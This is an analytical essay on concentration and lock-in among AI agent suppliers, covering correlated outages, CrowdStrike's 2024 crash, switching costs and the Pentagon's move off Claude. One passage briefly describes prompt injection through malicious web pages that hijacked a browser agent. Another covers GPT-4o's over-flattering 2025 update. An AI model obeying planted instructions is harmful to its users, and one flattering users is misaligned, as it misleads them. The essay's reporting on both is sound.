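In the simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI agents' choices were concentrated on a few carriers at first, then spread out. Fifty agents chose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents picked the same carrier, depending on the run. When GPT, Claude and Gemini agents faced the same set of carriers, they had the same favourite. The favourite couldn't carry everything, so it turned loads away and raised its price. Unrated carriers got some of the work, and their ratings came to reflect their real quality. Over five runs, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from an average of 79% to 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random.

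The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale and halved the customers' gains from trade. Mixing the three companies' models barely helped. The top three carriers ended with a 41% share, compared with 46% over ten runs with GPT alone, but the researchers ran the mixed market only five times, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The choice of model did matter, since Claude agents on their own ended up less concentrated than GPT or Gemini agents. Telling GPT agents how much room each carrier had left worked better than mixing models, cutting the top three's share to 29% and roughly doubling the customers' gains.

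Loads spread out mainly because capacity was limited. Even when the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the first day's favourite lost its lead, because a full lorry can't take another load. No such limit helps the vendor whose invoices look like fraud, since one agent's refusal to pay doesn't stop the next agent from refusing too.

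## When one fault reaches every user at once

Companies that share an agent platform can also lose it on the same day, though this need not raise the average loss. Suppose 100 firms use invoice agents, and each agent is down on 1% of days. On average, one firm a day has no agent, whether the firms use 100 unrelated systems or one system that fails for everybody. Each firm loses three or four days a year in both cases.

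But a shared system concentrates the failures on the same days. With unrelated systems, no agents fail on 37% of days. Five or more fail on the same day about once a year, and ten or more about once in 36,000 years. With the shared system, no agents fail on 99% of days, and all 100 firms' agents fail on the other 1%.

### When bunching does extra harm

Bunching matters when backup is limited. It wouldn't matter if each failure simply cost a firm $10,000. Suppose a bookkeeping bureau can process invoices by hand for five firms a day. It would turn away about one firm every four and a half years with unrelated systems, but 95 firms on every bad day, or about 347 a year, with the shared system.

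Bunching can also matter when firms depend on each other. A shop that can buy from either of two wholesalers loses its supply only if both fail on the same day. That happens about once in 27 years if their systems are unrelated, but three or four times a year if they share one. If the shop needs goods from both wholesalers, though, a shared system helps, because at least one wholesaler fails on about 2% of days with separate systems and on only 1% with a shared one.

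Losses may also grow faster than the number of firms affected. One bank that can't make payments for a day is a nuisance, but a hundred could start a panic. If harm grows with the square of the number of firms, the shared system does about 50 times as much harm on average as the separate ones. To do as little harm as they do, it could fail only once in 14 years. Other losses grow more slowly than the number of firms. For example, a tax office might extend its deadline if every firm's agent failed, but not if only one did.

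The comparison is a little unfair to the shared system, because an expert supplier may well fail less often than 100 firms that each maintain their own systems. Computer-security specialists have argued about this trade-off for more than twenty years.

### The Geer debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance made society vulnerable to "cascade failure", in which an attack spreads from one computer to the next. Worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, spread quickly because nearly every machine had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade group that had long opposed Microsoft published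 the report, but the argument doesn't depend on its publisher.

In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. Companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their systems, and a company with two systems may have to write its own software twice. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design defect.

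Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argued that one system run by experts is far safer than two run by people with less expertise. Two systems also give little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and an intruder can get in through whichever is weaker. Computers with the same operating system also differ in other ways. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because their networks and antivirus programs differed.

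Schneier and Geer were partly worried about different losses. Suppose two systems each have an independent 10% chance of a serious break-in each year. A firm that uses only one has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it splits its work evenly between the two, it has a 19% chance of at least one break-in but only a 1% chance of losing both halves. The firm should therefore prefer one system if it mainly fears leaked secrets, and two if it mainly fears all its work stopping at once.

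Geer's proposed limit also applied to a whole industry. Each firm could therefore use one system and avoid most of the costs that Aucsmith described, as long as different firms chose different ones. The gain may be smaller for agents, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On Windows, it starts before most other programs and has deep access to the system.

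In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of its software with a new detection feature. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because the tests accepted any value for the 21st. The updates that used the feature that spring did too, so they worked.

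On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out an update that checked the 21st value. The company's validation program approved the update because the program also assumed there would be 21 values. On customers' machines, the software looked for the missing value, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company released new versions of its software in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did not stage small updates like this one.

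Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number affected at 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected machines ran critical services, so the disruption was far larger than you would expect from that share.

The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet received the update, but it didn't repair those that had. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to fix them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99%, a normal level, by 29 July. The return to a normal level took nearly eleven days from the withdrawal, about 200 times as long as the update had been available. The percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the others were repaired.

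Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand after the CrowdStrike outage. Its chief executive said the outage cost the airline $500 million in five days, according to OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). Koenig (2024), in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, reports that Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights between Friday and Monday. Delta had sold over 90% of its seats that weekend, so it had few left for stranded passengers. Its crew-scheduling program also couldn't keep up with the number of changes.

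United cancelled nearly 1,500 flights but had almost recovered by Monday, so the same fault did much more lasting damage at one airline than at another. Southwest and Alaska, which didn't use CrowdStrike, had few cancellations. This is roughly what Geer's proposal would predict, since it holds that diversity between companies keeps part of an industry running.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes.

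### A fault that one company could undo

Staged release would have been less useful against the over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, because the few users who tried it first seemed to like it. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, so the ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release.

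OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, though not all of them would have encountered the faulty version. OpenAI took about three days to make its first correction, compared with CrowdStrike's 78 minutes. The full repair then took only about a day because nobody had to visit 40,000 servers.

Central hosting removes most of the work of repairing the software, but it doesn't help anyone find a fault sooner when users enjoy the faulty behaviour. It also can't undo what people did on the model's advice.

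### Outages at agent platforms

Central hosting also means that customers lose the service when the supplier's computers fail. These are some of the larger outages of 2026.

| Date | What failed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Claude's apps and Claude Code | Two to three hours |
| 25 July | ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex | About three hours |
| 29 September | Claude's website and API, Claude Code and the office agent Cowork | About an hour for most services |
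| 25 November | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the cloud version of Codex | About four hours |

Published outage durations can mislead when an incident involves more than one fault. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) gives almost 26 hours for the November outage, but that figure includes a separate fault in Codex's code reviews, which began after the first problem had cleared. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) shows that the original errors in September ended after 36 minutes, while a second fault kept many people from signing in or starting agent sessions.

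During Claude's outage in March, businesses that used it through its API could mostly keep working, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is Claude Still Down?* (2026). In July, OpenAI's API failed along with ChatGPT, so the outage also hit other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* reports that this was OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days and that an outage on 10 June 2025 lasted more than ten hours.

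Such outages add up to little time overall. Notebookcheck reports that over the 90 days to early September 2026, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, leaving about 8 and 13 hours of disruption respectively. Outages are more likely to interrupt long tasks than short questions. If Claude's 13 hours consisted of one-hour outages, they would affect 0.6% of questions but about 5% of eight-hour agent tasks. During an outage in August, one user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* predicted that people who had left agents running overnight would find the work undone in the morning. If the harness saves an agent's progress, an outage may only delay the task.

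On these figures, a second supplier would give excellent protection if the two companies' failures were unrelated, because both services would be down at once for only about 11 minutes a year.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted 34 minutes and was followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

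The outages affected agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Cowork, as well as chatbots. Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, also had problems, which it attributed to Claude and Grok, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google's Gemini was the best remaining fallback. Some of its users reported errors, but Google confirmed only a partial fault with newly created API keys.

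Nobody has established a common cause. If outages last about an hour, two suppliers with these records would have overlapping outages by chance about once in two and a half years. Three overlapping by chance is much less likely, though outages may cluster at the busiest times of day even without a shared fault. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", so companies that compete for customers may depend on the same building.

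Customers who switch suppliers during an outage could also spread it. If a supplier with 40% of the traffic failed and all its customers moved elsewhere, the remaining suppliers would have to carry 67% more than usual. Overload is a realistic problem, since Anthropic attributed its March outage to unprecedented demand. So far, though, there is little sign that outages at one supplier overload its rivals. During one ChatGPT outage, Claude and Gemini had only minor rises in traffic and mostly stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. But people often wait for an outage to end, while an agent with automatic switching could move its work within seconds.

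The best fallback depends on the fault. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the incidents it examined inside Microsoft. A customer who can get the same model through a second cloud provider may avoid many outages of this kind without rewriting the agent's instructions. But a second provider would not have protected against a fault in the model itself, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

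### Shared security flaws

Attackers can exploit weaknesses that many agents share, much as worms exploited flaws in Windows. A browser agent reads web pages and acts on them, so a malicious page can contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) reports that security researchers hijacked a browser agent this way in 2025, and that other attacks extracted users' private data from connected services.

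Agents built on similar models may be vulnerable to the same inputs, so an attack that works on one may work on others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their report is a guide to possible failures and doesn't measure how often this one occurs.

Schneier's point about Storm applies here, because agents that share a model don't all have the same defences. Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, can propose a new vendor but can't unblock it, so a forged invoice that the model failed to detect would still have to get past a person. An agent that used the same model but had permission to add vendors might pay the invoice.

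Outsiders can't easily tell how many agents share a weakness. The Cambridge-led AI Agent Index found published security incidents or concerns for only five of its 30 agents. Even a supplier that hosts its agent has to find a flaw before repairing it. CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong because their screens went blue, whereas an agent that pays a fraudster's invoice still appears to be working.

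## Technical lock-in and the cost of replacing an agent

If a supplier can't or won't fix a fault, a company can replace the model, the platform or both. Replacing the model sounds easy because many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that passes each request to a chosen model, and an engineer can change the choice by editing one line.

Replacing the model in a working product usually takes much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year while keeping the software around it. Of that group, only 13% described the change as almost effortless, while 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month. The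 new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% had to rework the surrounding software because performance fell, or went back to the old model.

These figures leave out companies that considered switching and decided against it, so they may understate the difficulty. But the question also covers upgrades from one supplier's model to its successor, so some of those weeks went to work that customers who stay with their supplier also have to do.

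Executives seem to underestimate the work of switching AI suppliers. Pipeline reports a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs, in which 89% of executives believed they could switch within four weeks. Two thirds had tried, and 58% of those said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than they expected. That figure combines failed moves with difficult ones, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up. In an IBM survey reported by CIO Dive, more than seven in ten respondents said leaving their main AI provider would be challenging. Zapier and IBM both gain if customers worry about dependence, so Marshall's figures are more useful.

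### What has to move

A company that changes only the model keeps most of what it has built. This table compares changing the model with changing the platform, again for an agent that handles invoices.

| Part | New model, same platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text carries over but needs retesting, and often rewriting | The same, sometimes in a new format |
| Tool connections | Usually keep working | Standard ones carry over, but sign-ins need setting up again |
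| Memory | Stays, though the new model may use it differently | Depends on what the old platform exports |
| Fine-tuned model | Training examples carry over, but the training does not | The same, unless the new platform can run the old model |
| Workflows | Stay, along with workarounds for the old model | Usually need rebuilding |
| Permissions | Stay | Need new identities and rules |
| Logs | Stay | May survive only as an archive |
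| Test sets | Cases and correct answers carry over, but every test needs a new run | The same, if the company can export them |

Many companies would struggle to fill in such a table for their own agents. The security company Snyk examined 3,044 organisations' systems and found about three times as many AI components as a list of their models would show, according to Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026). Nearly half the organisations had no declared model in their code, because they used AI through other companies' products. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, says in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that companies aren't sure what they need to migrate.

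Fine-tuning means training a model further on a company's own examples. This changes the numbers inside that model, and the changes don't work in a different one. PayPal fine-tuned a small, fast model for a shopping agent, which improved accuracy, but not enough. Marshall reports that the company later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work with every new model.

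Search indexes cause a similar problem. Many agents find relevant documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings from different models can't be compared, so a company that changes its embedding model must process all its documents again. A computer can do this without supervision, but the agent may then find different documents. The company can avoid this by keeping the old embedding model and changing only the model that reads the invoices.

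The two kinds of move differ most in how they affect workflows and memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly store an agent's knowledge and procedures outside the model, in memory stores and written "skills". This makes the model easier to replace, since the next one can read the same files. But if only one platform can load the file format, that platform becomes harder to leave.

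Changing the harness may also be riskier than changing the model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that harnesses cause the most severe differences in results, while the leading models are all very good. Box now tests models and harnesses together.

Logs contain the evidence for judging a replacement. For example, a year of invoices with the clerks' corrections shows what the right answers were. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* warns that this material often sits in one supplier's system. Stacklok sells software for running agents on open standards, so it has an interest in the warning, but its example is reasonable. When the app-building company Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, customers lost access to systems and data they depended on.

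A new platform also brings new contracts and approvals, and staff have to learn it.

### Why the same instructions produce different behaviour

Instructions to a model are written in ordinary language, which can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a company instructs its invoice agent to flag anything unusual. Two models could both follow that instruction, but one might flag 2% of invoices and the other 15%, because their developers rewarded different degrees of caution in training.

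Instructions accumulate workarounds, as harnesses do. If the first model kept booking credit notes as bills, an engineer might have added a warning never to process a document that mentions credit. A newer model might not make that mistake, but it could apply the warning literally and reject every invoice that mentions a credit limit.

Even two models from the same supplier can respond differently to the same instruction, according to Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri. In IT Brew, he gives the example of a pricing agent that unexpectedly lowers a price, so the company sells 10,000 items too cheaply. He recommends short, precise instructions, which different models are more likely to follow in the same way. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* notes that costs, delays and failure rates can also change even though nobody has changed the code.

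Two models with the same average score can make different mistakes. Suppose each handles 98% of 10,000 monthly invoices correctly, but they fail on different invoices. After a switch from one to the other, 200 invoices a month that the old model would have handled correctly will go wrong. The clerks who check the drafts know the old model's weak spots and may miss the new model's.

Small test sets don't help much in comparing models' error rates. On 200 invoices, a model that gets 2% wrong makes four mistakes on average and one that gets 3% wrong makes six, a gap that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to test each model on about 3,800 invoices. It would need fewer if both models processed the same invoices and made many of the same mistakes.

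Companies can make it much less risky to change an agent or its model later by preparing for the change. The sales-software company 6sense tests each new agent in seven areas. Its product chief, Kimberly Bloomston, told IT Brew that these tests make changing a model a routine check instead of a decision made on trust.

### When moving pays

A company should replace its agent if the monthly gain, multiplied by the number of months it lasts, exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose replacing an invoice agent costs $400,000 and a rival's agent would save $50,000 a month. Switching is then worthwhile only if the rival's lead lasts more than eight months. If it lasts four, the company loses $200,000 by switching.

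The calculation may give the same result four months later, when a different rival is ahead. A company can therefore rationally stay with one supplier for years even though a better product is always available. Over two years it gives up $1.2 million in savings, but switching to each new leader would take six moves and cost $2.4 million.

A company benefits from switching suppliers for as long as the new supplier stays ahead of the old one. The OECD found that a model stays among the best for only a few months, but that finding is about its lead over the whole market, which may be much shorter than its lead over the old supplier. If a company moves from supplier A to supplier B and supplier C then overtakes B, the company still benefits until A catches up with B.

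The eight months are sensitive to the details, as these variations on the example show.

| Variation | Months until the move pays for itself |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| One attempt in four fails, after the company has spent the full amount | 10.7 on average |
| Staying would cost $150,000 anyway, because the supplier is retiring the old model | 5 |
| Second move, reusing tests that made up half the cost of the first | 4 |
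| Ten times as many invoices, but only twice the switching cost | 1.6 |

The last line suggests that heavy users may be freer to move than small ones, as long as their agents aren't proportionately more complicated. Moving also takes time. If it takes one month of a four-month lead, only three months of savings remain, and the move saves money only if it costs less than $150,000.

When a company decides whether to replace a faulty agent, it counts only its own costs and savings. Suppose an agent wrongly withholds payments, costing the company $10,000 a month and its vendors $90,000. A $400,000 replacement would take 40 months to pay for itself, so the company will probably put up with the fault. If the company had to bear the vendors' losses too, the replacement would pay for itself in four months.

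### Suppliers that change the terms later

So far the supplier's prices have stayed the same after the customer has built on its platform. Economists call it "hold-up" when one side invests in a relationship and the other then takes the proceeds.

Xie models hold-up for outside developers who build agents for a platform. The platform first announces how much of their work developers may take elsewhere, developers then decide how much to invest, and the platform sets its fees last. Suppose a developer could spend $60,000 on an agent for customs forms that would earn $100,000. Once it is built, the platform can raise its fees until the developer is barely better off staying than leaving. If the agent would be worth only $20,000 elsewhere, the developer keeps about $20,000 and loses about $40,000 on the investment. A developer who foresees this won't build the agent, and the platform earns nothing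 from it.

Now suppose the developer may take the agent's settings, connectors and track record to a rival, where the agent would be worth $70,000. The platform must leave the developer at least that much, so the developer gains $10,000 and the platform collects $30,000. Both are better off than they would be if the developer couldn't leave.

In Xie's hypothetical numerical example, the platform earns most when it allows 42% of the maximum portability. Each developer then invests about twice as much as it would with no portability. The platform allows less portability than would be best for society because it counts money that developers keep as a loss. A platform can also allow more than is best for society, if moving agents between platforms causes enough duplicated work or security problems.

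A right to leave limits what a platform can take while still letting it change its terms. The platform could instead promise to keep its fees low, but a promise that covers every case is hard to write, because computing costs change and the platform may need to stop sending work to an agent that has become unsafe.

That right is of little use unless another platform accepts what the developer brings. A record of 10,000 correctly completed customs forms may be no guide to how well the agent will perform on a different model. Each platform may also wait for the other to pay for a common format, so neither does. Xie's basic model leaves out price competition between several similar platforms, and a platform that exploited its developers could lose future developers to a competitor.

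Hold-up can affect the companies that deploy software too. VMware sells software that lets one server do the work of many, and large companies had built their data centres around it. After Broadcom bought VMware, it stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to subscriptions. theCUBE Research puts the average price increase at around 150% and cites a 2026 survey in which 86% of organisations were reducing their use of VMware. Customers respond, but they pay the higher price while they work on leaving.

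Language models have become cheaper, but *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that leaving a supplier could still become harder, because the supplier's main source of profit would then be connections and stored memory. The paper supports this mainly with economic reasoning.

### What open protocols carry across

Open protocols reduce the share of an investment that is tied to one platform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Connecting 20 tools to five platforms could take 100 separate connectors without a shared standard, but takes 25 implementations with one, because each tool and each platform needs to support the protocol only once. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have adopted MCP, and a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation now governs it.

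Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026*, based on a survey of senior technical leaders, reports that nearly half of software companies use MCP in live products. They may not be using it to avoid dependence, since only 35% of the software teams strongly preferred an open-source platform for it, and the ability to connect tools quickly is a sufficient reason to adopt a standard.

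In 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, and other agents can send it tasks without knowing how it works inside. A company could replace its invoice agent without changing its purchasing agent, as long as the new invoice agent accepts the same tasks.

Neither protocol moves the agent itself to another platform. Sign-ins and the choice of model still depend partly on the platform, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes, and stored memory and search indexes can be expensive to export. Stacklok says that most platforms also have their own formats for agent definitions, tests and policies. MCP lets a new agent look up a vendor, but it doesn't transfer the old agent's record that the vendor always lists freight separately.

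In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) compares lock-in to agent platforms with lock-in to databases. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works with nearly any supplier's product. But Oracle also offered its own extension, PL/SQL, and companies wrote decades of business rules in it. According to Messer, a company that wanted to leave Oracle could keep its SQL but had to rewrite everything else. He likens MCP to SQL and a platform's own workflow language to PL/SQL.

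Memory-import tools cover part of what the protocols leave out. With those for chat assistants, the old assistant typically lists what it has stored about the user in plain text, and the user gives the list to the new one. This works well for simple facts, such as a preferred currency or the usual account for electricity bills.

A finance department that moves its agent's memory to a new agent as a list of facts loses much of what the old agent accumulated. The list might include the rule that one vendor's invoices belong to two departments, but not the 40 corrections that led to the rule or the exception that a clerk approved in March. The new agent then can't tell whether the rule is still valid. Memory can also contain information that the company has no right to pass on, and the old agent may leave things out of its summary without anyone noticing. Moving the underlying records is safer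 than moving the summary, if the platform lets customers export them.

### Agents that do the moving

Much of the $400,000 in the example would pay for labour, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects agents to take over. Its examples include payroll systems and customer databases, which companies keep for years largely because replacing them is so much trouble. An agent could run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. Success is easy to recognise, since a company can check whether the data arrived and the payments went through. The paper predicts that agents will push this kind of switching cost towards zero.

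Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that suppliers can no longer lock customers in by refusing to provide a connection, because an agent can read the screen and click the buttons as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Suppliers can still forbid automated access in their terms of service or set traps for bots, so a closed system remains harder to leave than an open one.

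Engineers have already used agents to rewrite very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the conversion took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

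The GitHub project is especially relevant because it rebuilt a harness, one of the hardest parts to move to another platform. Decades of PL/SQL code are also much less of an obstacle if an agent can translate them in weeks. Both are strong reasons to think that lock-in through code is weakening quickly.

Both projects were easier than leaving a supplier in one respect, because the engineers had all the code they needed, while a customer of a hosted platform may not be able to see the harness at all. Three and a half months is fast for 800,000 lines, but a switch that took that long would use up most of a rival's four-month lead.

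Checking is the larger obstacle. Engineers can test a translated program by comparing its results with the old one's, because the two should match exactly. But a new invoice agent is supposed to make some decisions differently, and someone has to judge whether the differences are improvements. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent a match between two data fields or drop an important one, which corrupts records without any visible failure. If an agent copied invoice totals without tax into a field for totals with tax, every payment would go through but be too small.

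*Some Simple Economics of AGI* mainly argues that AI lowers the cost of work faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes human time. This limits the paper's own prediction about switching. Suppose $300,000 of the $400,000 switching cost pays for moving and rebuilding, and $100,000 pays for people to check the results. If agents cut the first part by 90%, the total falls to $130,000 and the move pays for itself in 2.6 months, so a four-month lead is long enough to justify it. But if checking accounts for the $300,000, the total falls only to $310,000, the move takes 6.2 months to pay for itself, and the company doesn't switch. Using a second model as the checker would save money, but it might miss the same errors as the first.

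Marshall's survey suggests that checking and rework still take a lot of time. Coding agents were widely available throughout the year it covers, yet 70% of the companies that changed models needed at least a few weeks to do so. Some of those changes happened early in the year, with weaker agents, so the next such survey will be a better test.

Customers already switch readily when little ties them to one developer's models. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection, closed models from the four leading US developers handled only 23% of traffic by July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The paper concludes that customers can overcome switching costs when the difference in price and performance is large enough. However, people who choose OpenRouter want to be able to switch, so the figure is weak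 evidence about companies whose agents are connected to their accounts.

Cheap rewriting could also create a new dependence. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the term "software production lock-in" to describe a company's inability to build or maintain its software without a particular model and its tools. A company that rewrites its programs with one supplier's agent is no longer tied to its old code, but may come to need that agent for every later change. This seems a milder problem than the one it replaces, because the finished code runs without the agent and another supplier's agent can read it.

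## Organisational lock-in and two attempts to withdraw a model

Even if agents take over most of the technical work of changing suppliers, people will have arranged their jobs around the old system, and some won't want to give it up. This affected two withdrawals in 2025 and 2026. The US Defense Department took more than seven months to stop using Claude, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it within days and removed it again six months later.

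### What ties an organisation to an agent

A company that adopts an invoice agent usually changes its procedures. Clerks who used to type in every invoice now look only at the ones the agent flags, and the manager signs a weekly list that the agent prepares. If a replacement flags different invoices or can't produce the list, the company has to change its procedures again.

Some managers also require their staff to use AI. One US defence official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A rule like that doesn't favour any supplier, but it makes it harder to return to working without AI.

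Manual skills can fade when people stop using them. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The two groups were different patients, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. These doctors were still doing colonoscopies every week, whereas a clerk might go two years without processing an invoice by hand. Lost skill also makes it harder to choose a replacement system, because someone has to know the right answers.

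An existing contract can make switching to a better product not worth the money. A company with a year left on a contract at $20,000 a month owes $240,000 whether it stays or leaves. To justify switching, a rival's agent at the same price would have to be worth $240,000 more than the current one over that year, plus the cost of moving.

The main burden of security approvals is delay. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

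A manager who chose a poor agent may be reluctant to admit it. In a 1976 experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, business students gave imaginary research money to one of a company's divisions, learned how the division had performed and then decided how much more to give it. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more than students who had inherited the choice. Because the money was imaginary, the experiment is weak evidence of what a finance director would do. A newly appointed manager, by contrast, may be tempted to replace a good agent to make an impression.

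### When everybody stops checking

People can also get locked into the habit of trusting AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models a choice between using AI responsibly, which includes checking its work when necessary, and passing the work on with little or no checking.

Suppose two accountants, Ana and Ben, use an AI agent to keep the same set of books. Whoever skips the checks saves two hours a week, but Ana and Ben each lose an hour and a half to the mistakes that get through. This table shows how many hours Ana gains or loses.

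| | Ben checks | Ben skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana checks | 0 | −1.5 |
| Ana skips the checks | +0.5 | −1 |

Ana is half an hour better off skipping the checks whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So they both skip them, and each loses an hour a week.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hila specifies only the order of the four outcomes, so the hours are an illustration. The temptation to skip the checks is stronger in a bigger group. If ten accountants share the three hours of repairs equally, anyone who skips the checks saves two hours and spends only 18 minutes fixing the resulting mistakes. If all ten skip them, each still ends up losing an hour overall.

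Hila then adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies. A person's benefit from delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who delegate. But past some level of adoption, quality falls because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

Suppose that checked work scores 100 for quality and takes four hours, or 25 points an hour. Delegated work scores 90 and takes two hours, or 45 points an hour. When everyone delegates, the bonus adds 10 points an hour. If the quality of delegated work then falls from 90 to 60, delegating is still worth 40 points an hour (30 + 10), so nobody goes back to checking. People would go back only if quality fell below 30, or below 50 without the bonus.

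Hila calls this "delegation lock-in". Careful workers also stop checking because they can't match the output of colleagues who don't. They are locked in to a way of working, and a company could replace Claude with GPT without changing it. Faults can still go uncorrected for longer, because fewer people are looking for them.

The result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If repairing each person's unchecked mistakes takes Ana and Ben only half an hour each, both gain an hour a week by skipping the checks, and there is no dilemma. This becomes more likely as models make fewer errors. If the person who skips the checks has to do most of the repairs, that person has a good reason to check. Hila also asserts that skills and quality decline with mass adoption, but doesn't measure either.

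Dividing quality by effort is a questionable way to value some kinds of work, because it treats halving the effort as equal to doubling the quality. Few companies would accept that for payments to vendors. An employer can also require checks and record who did them. Hila allows for this, and describes one possible outcome in which institutions impose audits and disclosure rules and another in which a minority of people keep checking. The model therefore explains how a group could get stuck, but does not show how often it would happen.

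### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks in late 2024, and it won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. In early 2026, Claude was still the only model from an AI company on those networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, later told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

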